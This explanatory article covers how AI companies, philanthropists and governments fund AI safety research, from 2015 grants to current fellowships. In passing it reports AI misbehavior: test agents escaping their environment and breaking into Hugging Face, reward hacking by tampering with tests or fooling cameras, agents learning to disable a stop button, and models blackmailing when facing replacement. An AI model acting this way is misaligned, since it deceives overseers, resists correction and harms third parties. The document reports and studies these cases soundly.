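# How AI companies sponsor AI safety research, and what this does to the field

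## Who does AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals that nobody intended. The companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do a lot of this research themselves. They also give money, computing power and access to their models to researchers at universities, nonprofits and elsewhere. These companies therefore pay for part of the research on their own products, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether this benefits the field.

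In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab listed safety problems it would like outsiders to work on. One was whether extra training could improve a model's defensive cybersecurity skills while barely improving its offensive ones. The skills that let a model find and patch a hole in software also let an attacker break into systems that nobody has patched yet. This is a problem of misuse, where the model does what its user asks and the danger comes from the user.

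Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Developers train models partly by scoring their output and reinforcing whatever scores well. If a model is scored on how many tests its program passes, it may learn to tamper with the tests, because tampering earns the same score as writing a working program. Alignment researchers study how such gaps between the score and the goal arise, how to detect them in a finished model, and how to train models without them.

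### The institutions and their funders

Company labs, universities, nonprofits and government institutes all do AI safety research. Company labs are the research arms of firms that build advanced models, such as Google DeepMind. Universities have safety groups such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which dates from 2016, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field. Nonprofits include Redwood Research, which studies, among other things, "AI control", meaning ways to use a model safely even if its goals turn out to be wrong. Government institutes include the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

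Companies, philanthropists and governments pay for AI safety research. For example, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund called The Alignment Project, a grant it announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mostly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The US agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a program called AI Forge. Its current awards to American universities are about $1.5 million each over one year, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to the field's funders.

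A single project often draws on government, companies and philanthropy. The UK AI Security Institute created and runs The Alignment Project, whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Philanthropic funders also back it, such as Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The fund holds over £27 million, roughly a fifth of it from an OpenAI grant of about £5.6 million.

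Company money and philanthropic money are also getting harder to tell apart. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its program on AI risks. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff are likely to give away some of their shares in the company. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away a tenth of it each year, about $37 billion a year would go to causes of every kind. This projection depends on both companies selling shares to the public. TNW concludes that if AI shares fell, the budget for scrutinizing AI companies would fall too.

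This dependence lies more in the future than the present, since Coefficient's money comes mainly from Facebook. Some funders have taken precautions anyway. Manifund notes that the Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it keeps no stake in the AI companies it invests in and donates the shares to a malaria charity.

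### In-house, sponsored and joint research

"Company safety research" can mean three things, and confusing them leads to bad arguments. In-house research is done by a company's own employees. In sponsored research, outsiders do the work and the company contributes money, computing credits, model access or staff time. In joint research, staff from two or more companies work together, for instance to test one another's models or inspect one another's precautions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund that spends mostly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting such inspections between leading labs.

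Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a fund of over $10 million for AI safety research in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, together with several philanthropic donors (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). This is sponsorship, because independent researchers do the research. Some of what companies spend on safety doesn't fund research. For example, OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models adds about 20% to the computing they need, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), but this is a cost of running the models.

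In-house research is probably far larger than sponsorship, though companies publish little that would confirm this. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should know how labs divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week at one company is weak evidence, and the estimate depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work.

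Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research nonprofit Epoch AI. Only part of that went to research. If that part were a tenth, a share chosen only for illustration, six percent of the research spending would be about $60 million in three months, before salaries. That is eight times OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project.

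### What a sponsor can give

Cash is the simplest and most flexible gift, since researchers can spend it on salaries, equipment or a rival's products. They can spend computing credits only on the sponsor's own service. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models further. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, has promised British academic labs computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, as reported in The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Donated computing may cost the giver much less than its market price, so such a figure may overstate what the sponsor spends.

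Some sponsors also contribute people's time, which is harder to price than a cash grant. The Alignment Project offers some of its grantees expert support as well as money, and Mercor, which sells AI training data, includes the time of specialists from its platform in a $5 million safety fund.

Companies also provide model access, meaning permission to use a model in ways ordinary customers cannot, for example before its release or with its safeguards removed. Access can matter more than cash because a researcher who loses a grant can apply to another funder, but only the company that built an unreleased model can let anyone examine it. OpenAI says that work that depends on access to the most advanced models and on a great deal of computing is often difficult for independent researchers.

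In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Redwood had the staff to do this because Coefficient had awarded it about $36.6 million the previous November. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that such organizations clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He is describing his own grantees, but the size of the grant supports his claim. Although philanthropy paid for the expertise, the investigators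 could not begin until OpenAI gave them access.

Much safety research needs no such permission. The Alignment Project funds work in game theory, cryptography and the theory of computation, which a mathematician can do with only a salary. Researchers can also study open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone may download. For this kind of work, money from an AI company is about as useful as money from any other funder.

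### How much money there is

The table gives a selection of current sums. They cover different periods and reflect different ideas of what counts as safety, so they are useful mainly for comparing orders of magnitude.

| Source of money | Kind | Sum | Period | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropy | Over $1 billion | 2026, expected | Manifund |
| OpenAI Foundation | Philanthropy, from a stake in OpenAI | $250 million | 2026, expected | Manifund |
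| Longview Philanthropy | Philanthropy | $200 million | 2026, expected | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Philanthropy | $64 million | 2026, expected | Manifund |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | $159 million | Total to June 2026 | *A Genealogy of AI Safety* |
| ARIA, a British research agency | Government | $74 million | Total to June 2026 | *A Genealogy of AI Safety* |
| Nvidia | Company, in computing power | $250 million | Five years from October 2026 | The News International |
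| AI Safety Fund | Companies and philanthropy | Over $10 million | Since October 2023 | Frontier Model Forum |
| OpenAI, to The Alignment Project | Company | $7.5 million | One grant | OpenAI |
| Mercor | Company | $5 million | Announced September 2026 | Manifund |

Manifund's estimates of giving by the 13 main grantmakers add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with about $566 million for 2025. Both totals are too high by an unknown amount, since they count grants from one funder to another twice, and many of the entries are best guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, had not published a list of its grants in this area by November 1. Even so, funding has grown. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's own commitments to technical safety research, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million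 in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. For comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that effective altruists, whose charitable movement was behind much of the early funding, spent about $40 million in 2019.

There is not yet a clean breakdown of AI safety funding between companies, philanthropy and governments. The closest is Trace, a public database that sorts grants by funder and by cause. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders. Manifund, which built it, warns that an AI system assigned most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders who do not report their giving are guesses.

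Philanthropy still looks like the largest source of money for AI safety research outside the companies, though governments have become serious funders. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this is doubtful because it counts only grants that its compiler could list individually and leaves out donors' overall totals and pledges. Its total from all sources for the two and a half years to June 2026 is about $335 million, which is less than Coefficient alone says it committed in 2025.

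Direct cash from AI companies is small compared with either. The companies are important sponsors because of what they own. Coefficient's entire planned giving on AI safety for 2026 would cover about nine days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure.

### The dispute

Hardly anyone objects to AI companies making their own products safer, but there are four main views on whether their sponsorship of other people's research helps the field. The companies and their defenders say it gives outside researchers money, computing power and access they would otherwise lack, and funds ideas the companies would not pursue themselves. Critics who speak of capture believe that a field that relies on AI companies for its resources will come to favor their interests, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Others reject the sponsorship outright because they think even sound research helps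 the sponsors race to build more powerful systems, by improving their reputation and giving them techniques they can use in their products. A fourth group would accept the money if it came through a body that the company does not control and that chooses the projects itself.

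## How company laboratories came to sponsor safety research, 2015 to 2023

Philanthropists paid for the first organized round of AI safety grants in 2015. In the following years, a charity gave a large sum to a lab, and labs began to publish safety research with universities and with each other. By the end of 2023, the companies building the most advanced models were also funding outside researchers through their own industry body.

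### Philanthropy pays first

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit then run entirely by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. So did the founders of DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought in 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016). Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, then gave the institute $10 million. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers thought safety was important and that he agreed with them. Later that year he helped to found OpenAI.

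Nearly 300 teams applied, and the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Researchers at Berkeley and Oxford were to study how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them. Other projects covered the economic effects of AI, human control of weapons, and systems that explain their decisions. Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million, so Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) added $1,186,000 for good proposals that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Open Philanthropy described the round as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

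The grants were small. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. Some strong applicants withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected the low budgets were part of the reason. It thought this might also explain why few of the funded projects dealt with deep learning (the training of large neural networks), already the most active part of AI research. If so, the first academic safety money partly failed to reach research on the kind of AI that companies were building.

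By the spring of 2017 the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the researchers had organized or joined 87 workshops. But Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) also recorded a growing worry that some applicants were applying the label "safety research" to work they would have done anyway. Critics now make the same complaint about company sponsorship. No AI company paid for these grants, so money for a new subject must itself be part of the temptation to relabel work, whoever gives it.

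### A charity funds a lab

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years, more than four times the value of the whole 2015 round. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and most of its work went into making AI more capable. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

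Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this partnership than from the work it would fund. It reasoned that if extremely powerful AI arrived within about 20 years, the few leading labs would have far more influence on the outcome than organizations that only studied the risks. It also thought that researchers would need such labs to do safety work effectively, especially if industry pulled ahead of universities. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met its criteria.

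People who object to company sponsorship often fear that funders gain influence over those they pay. In this case Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with safety, openly sought that influence over OpenAI. Open Philanthropy said it usually avoids providing too much of an organization's budget because the organization may come to depend on its funder and answer mainly to it. It felt comfortable funding OpenAI because OpenAI had other sources of money, though these also limited what Open Philanthropy could achieve by threatening to withdraw.

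Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant. The ties made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI as an outsider would, though they don't show that the grant was a mistake.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

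*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) appeared nine months before the OpenAI grant and set out a program of safety research that a company lab could readily take up. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Christiano of Berkeley. One of the 2015 Future of Life Institute grants supported Christiano, who did a small part of his work at OpenAI. Company salaries and philanthropic money therefore both supported the paper.

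Its subject is accidents, meaning harmful behavior that a system's designers did not intend. The authors describe five problems and illustrate each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designers could penalize broken vases, but they could never list everything it should leave alone.
- Reward hacking: designers reward the robot when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
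- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away a candy wrapper and keep a stray cellphone. People cannot check every such decision, so it has to learn the difference from occasional checks.
- Safe exploration: the robot learns by experiment, and it may safely try out ways of mopping, but it must never try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: the robot moves from an office to a factory floor, where habits that worked well before are dangerous, and it doesn't notice that anything has changed.

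Side effects and reward hacking arise when designers specify the wrong goal. Scalable oversight matters when designers know the right goal but it is impractical to check it often. Safe exploration and distributional shift are problems that can arise during learning, or because of it, even when the goal is correct.

Google hoped to change how people discussed AI safety. On the company's research blog, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in "real machine learning research". The paper proposes experiments for doing this. In one, a simulated agent has to move a block through a room full of vases without being told to avoid them. The layout changes each time, so the agent cannot memorize a safe path. The experiment tests whether a general penalty for disturbing its surroundings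 would teach the agent to leave the vases alone. The paper also proposes a speech recognition system that can tell when noise or an unfamiliar accent has made its transcription unreliable.

Many of these problems were not new, as Christiano and OpenAI's Greg Brockman acknowledged in remarks quoted in eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016). But a researcher could now do a safety experiment and publish the result without having an opinion about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Companies also had ordinary business reasons to care about safety. Amodei and colleagues describe an advertising system that displays popular ads in larger type, which attracts more clicks and makes those ads seem even more popular. They also warn that even small accidents could cause "a justified loss of trust" in automated systems.

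Nonprofit funders welcomed the paper. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, wrote that the Future of Life Institute was "super excited" to see labs at Google and OpenAI leading such collaborations. Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would most like to fund. Both had ties to the paper or its authors that could have affected their judgment. Krakovna had commented on it before publication and her institute had funded Christiano, while Karnofsky noted that four of the six authors were his organization's friends and advisers.

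"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists privacy, fairness, security, deliberate misuse, transparency and economic policy as related subjects that deserve work, but does not take them up. It also distinguishes its approach from the more philosophical work on superintelligence at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Because the paper treats an accident as a departure from what the designers intended, its framework cannot count it as an accident if a company knowingly builds something that harms other people. The framework also does not help anyone decide whether a company should build a particular system at all.

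A company would find these omissions convenient, but that is weak evidence that Google asked for them. Half of the authors worked elsewhere, and two of the six had already written about AI safety informally. There is also a good scientific reason to start with testable problems.

### A stop button and a partnership

Earlier in June 2016, DeepMind had worked with Oxford on a narrower problem. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) considered an AI agent that learns by trial and error while a person stands ready to press a "big red button" if it does something dangerous. Because each press may cost the agent reward, it may learn over time to prevent the interruptions, for example by disabling the button.

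Orseau and Armstrong formally defined an agent that does not learn this, and proved that some existing methods already meet the definition. One is Q-learning, in which the agent estimates how good an action is by assuming that it will make the best available choices afterward. An interruption changes what the agent does next but not that assumption, so the agent does not come to see interrupted actions as worse. In a related method called Sarsa, the agent learns from what it actually did next, including interruptions, so the method needs a small modification to meet the definition.

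The collaboration produced a theorem about learning methods, not a device for stopping dangerous machines, but eWeek described it as an effort to develop "a kill switch for rogue AI systems". Such coverage is good publicity for a company, though it doesn't show that DeepMind did the research to get it. DeepMind's contribution was the time of its employee, Orseau. Armstrong held a named fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute and was also affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

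That September, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that would conduct research and recommend good practice. It would study the reliability of AI systems, as well as fairness, transparency and privacy, which *Concrete Problems* had set aside. The companies pledged an undisclosed sum over several years, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Each company would hold one of the board's ten seats, and people from universities and nonprofits would hold the other five. The founders said they did not intend to lobby governments.

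The companies were fairly open about wanting to build trust. Amazon's director of machine learning, Ralf Herbrich, said the partnership would "improve customer trust and benefit society". Suleyman (2016), writing for DeepMind in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, spoke of openness and accountability. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, wrote that the project appeared to be aimed partly at defusing public fears of AI. That was a reporter's inference, although Herbrich's remark makes it plausible. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* traces the idea to about a year of conversations among the companies' research scientists, which suggests a less calculated beginning.

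### Learning from human preferences

By 2017 Amodei and Christiano were both at OpenAI, and they worked with Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Miljan Martic of DeepMind on scalable oversight. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) says the DeepMind team worked with OpenAI because it believed safety research should be open and collaborative, so that good practices spread as widely as possible.

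The problem was how to train a system toward a goal that people can recognize but cannot easily write down. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to earn as much reward as it can. Normally a programmer writes the formula that calculates the reward. That is easy if the goal is a high score in a video game, and much harder if the goal is for a simulated robot to do a graceful backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgments. Their method works as follows:

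1. The agent acts in a simulation, at first more or less at random, and the software selects pairs of video clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give points to each moment of behavior, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
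4. The agent practices to earn as many of these predicted points as possible. Its behavior changes, the software selects new clips, and the cycle continues.

To turn choices into points, the researchers assumed that the chance of someone preferring clip A to clip B depends on the clips' total points, R(A) and R(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the totals are equal, the chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A is ahead by one point, it is about 73%, and by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, because they make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. To save effort, they trained several predictors and mostly showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed. This was a crude way of finding informative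 questions, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. It also reports that a reward formula OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than ordinary training because people rewarded the agent for getting closer to the cars ahead. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level.

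Some of the failures were instances of reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth, but an agent trained on human approval can still earn that approval by deceiving the people who give it.

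Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labor at the US minimum wage. A university group could have afforded many such runs, so the labs' main contribution in 2017 was the salaries of skilled researchers. Outsiders did not yet need a company's computers or its unreleased models to do work like this. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT.

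### ChatGPT and the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and politicians soon took a much closer interest in AI. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before Congress and invited "regulatory interventions" by governments. In July the White House announced a voluntary agreement on safeguards with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of the seven then founded the Frontier Model Forum on July 26.

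Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the Frontier Model Forum would advance safety research, identify good practices and share information with governments and others. In their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to coordinate research on scalable oversight, how models work internally, resistance to attack and access for independent researchers. They planned to begin with a public library of tests for advanced models. Their AI Safety Fund followed in October.

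The Forum gave outsiders less power than the Partnership on AI had given them. Only organizations that developed and deployed advanced models could join. The founding companies would set up an executive board to run the Forum, while people with other backgrounds would sit on an advisory board. The founders also made working with policymakers one of the Forum's main purposes, whereas the Partnership's founders had said they did not intend to lobby.

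Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told him that companies approach policymakers on behalf of their shareholders, and that regulators would always know less about the technology than the people who built it. Fagan expected lawmakers to be cautious about the Forum but to use it anyway. He thought policymakers were responsible for avoiding lax rules written largely by industry.

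Given the sequence of events, political attention probably encouraged the companies to sponsor research together and in public. Their announcement presented the Forum alongside government efforts and offered to support them. One could infer that the companies hoped to weaken or delay regulation, but the announcement contains no direct evidence of this. The dates also fit a more generous explanation, that more capable models created more safety problems and the companies wanted help with them. Fear of regulation after ChatGPT cannot explain why Google and OpenAI were publishing safety research in 2016, but it better explains why rival companies publicly backed and funded a joint body in 2023, within months of their appearances in Washington.

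The companies also employed people who had helped build the field with philanthropic money. Amodei reviewed applications to the Future of Life Institute for Open Philanthropy in 2015, wrote about AI accidents at Google in 2016, and worked on human feedback at OpenAI in 2017. When the Forum began in 2023, he spoke for Anthropic as its chief executive. Christiano went from a Future of Life Institute grant to a job at OpenAI. The funding of safety research changed partly because researchers took their interests to new employers, so companies did not simply impose an agenda on the field from outside.

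## How company grants, fellowships and credits work

Since 2023, AI companies have supported outside safety researchers through a pooled industry fund, their own programs, and contributions of money or computing power to funds that others run. Some recipients work closely with a company's staff on a project the staff suggested, while others may never deal with the company.

### The industry's pooled fund

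The four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum paid for the AI Safety Fund, worth over $10 million, together with Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, and the McGovern and Packard foundations. At first, a nonprofit called the Meridian Institute, rather than the companies, ran the fund.

Meridian awarded the first grants in 2024 to researchers it had approached, without an open competition, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The grants paid for new ways to measure what advanced models can do and how dangerous they are, such as red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Meridian promised to make the results public. It would only fund research on models that companies had already deployed, so grantees could not use the money to examine a model before its release.

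In late 2024 the fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the testing of AI agents, and AI-made text, images and other media. It received more than 100 and chose 11, which share over $5 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. With its grant, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is building monitors that look for scheming (a model secretly working against the people it serves) without seeing inside the model. Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. A University of Toronto team is studying whether penalties can keep order among interacting AI agents.

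Meridian ran the fund when it invited these proposals, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum took over the fund and, in December 2025, announced the winners. The Forum called the review rigorous but didn't name the reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meridian or the Forum made the final choices.

The companies' own industry body now controls the rest of the money and plans to spend it on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent obstacles in AI safety and security. A narrow call for proposals gives a funder more say over what researchers study than a broad one does, but it may also be a sensible way to spend the small sum that remains. There is no sign in the 11 projects that the companies steered money away from awkward subjects, and several of the projects could produce evidence that the sponsors' products help attackers.

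### OpenAI's Superalignment grants

OpenAI started a program of about the same size, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, in December 2023. It named the program after its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI dissolved the team the following May. It offered university labs, nonprofits and individuals grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and promised them an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Applicants did not need experience in alignment.

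OpenAI listed the research it most wanted to fund, though applicants could propose other work:

- Weak-to-strong generalization: if a weak supervisor trains a much stronger model, does the model learn the task the supervisor meant, or does it copy the supervisor's mistakes?
- Interpretability: can researchers understand what happens inside a model well enough to build a lie detector for it?
- Scalable oversight: can AI systems help people to judge the work of other AI systems when the work is too complex for people alone?

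OpenAI did not pay for all of its $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants program, which it announced "in partnership with Eric Schmidt". A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote, without citing evidence, that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures. If that is right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million while choosing the topics and winners for the whole program.

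OpenAI asked grantees only for a brief email every quarter and a write-up at the end, usually the paper itself, and expected them to make their results public. Universities would generally receive the money as a gift, which tends to carry fewer conditions than a research contract. OpenAI capped overhead, the share a university takes for buildings and administration, at 10% of a project's direct costs. It might pay longer grants year by year after a light review of progress, which would let it end the funding early.

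Graduate students could apply to OpenAI for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, not their universities, would decide how to use it. It also planned to invite all grantees to office hours and an online chat group with its researchers. This would help newcomers and also give OpenAI's staff an informal way to influence the work.

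One grant funded research at Oxford's engineering department on the internal reasoning of language models. Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student, had devised the research agenda, and the grant let him pursue it for his doctorate. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), fewer than 2% of applicants succeeded. A funder this selective can get the research it prefers without asking anyone to change their plans. OpenAI therefore controlled this program mainly through selection, and the light reporting rules are little evidence of how much control it had.

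### Fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company has more influence over fellows, because its own researchers supervise them. The Anthropic Fellows program pays people to do safety research for four months, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic wants them to study "some of Anthropic's highest priority AI safety research questions". Its researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one to develop with a mentor. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, handles the applications and interviews.

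For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered American fellows $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 per person over four months. Two hundred fellows at that rate would cost about $25 million, well over twice the size of the AI Safety Fund, although earlier cohorts may have cost less. So open grant competitions, the best-known form of sponsorship, may no longer be the largest.

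Fellows mostly use open-source models and the same paid services as Anthropic's customers, so the program gives them mentors and money more than special access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic wants each project to lead to something public, such as a paper, and says that over 65% of fellows have published their fellowship work. In its terms for the 2026 cohorts, it said that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. The rate may have fallen, or recent fellows may not have finished writing.

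Some of the results matter well beyond Anthropic. In a project on "subliminal learning," a "teacher" model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Harmful traits spread the same way, even after strict filtering of the data, but only if both models started from the same base model. This is a risk for any developer who trains one model on another's output. In another project, fellows gave 16 leading models control of a simulated company's email. Models from several developers engaged in harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals.

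Other results went directly into Anthropic's products. One fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic calls this method a key component of the safeguards it used to deploy its more dangerous models. The public benefits from such work, but a company would have good commercial reasons to pay for it even if it weren't called safety research.

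The program has also expanded beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice to engineering students, lists five tracks for January 2027: AI safety, AI security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and the performance of machine-learning systems. The last two could help make models safer but are also central to making them more capable, so counting every Anthropic fellow as a safety researcher would soon overstate the number of people working on safety.

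OpenAI started a similar program, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, in 2026. It runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI researchers mentor the fellows, who can use desks at Constellation if they want. The program's priorities include safety evaluation, ethics, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse (OpenAI, 2026). Each fellow receives a stipend, computing support and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. By the end, each must produce "a substantial research output", such as a paper or a dataset. The first group is still at work, so there are no finished results to judge.

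Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* notes that fellows in such programs typically have no direct authority over product releases. OpenAI gave no details of how it would use their findings in product decisions. That is normal for outside research, but it means a company can sponsor a study of a danger without promising to act on the results.

More than 35% of fellows in Anthropic's past cohorts have joined its staff to work on safety, so the program also serves as an extended assessment of potential hires.

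### The UK's Alignment Project

Companies play a much smaller part in The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025. It started with just over £15 million from governments, philanthropists, investors and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By early 2026, when UK AISI announced the first winners, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and the total had reached £27 million.

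UK AISI wrote the research priorities and ran the competition. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Reviewers judged each short proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and chose 101 to go further. Each team then had four weeks to improve its plan with a "research sponsor" from the institute. Expert reviewers and a board, but not the research sponsors, made the final assessment. Sixty projects won grants, which averaged around £450,000.

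OpenAI says its grant of about £5.6 million does not influence how the fund selects projects and only increases the number it can afford. At the average grant size, the money pays for about 12 extra projects. The timing supports OpenAI's claim, because full applications were due in October 2025 and UK AISI did not list OpenAI among the backers when it issued the rules for that round.

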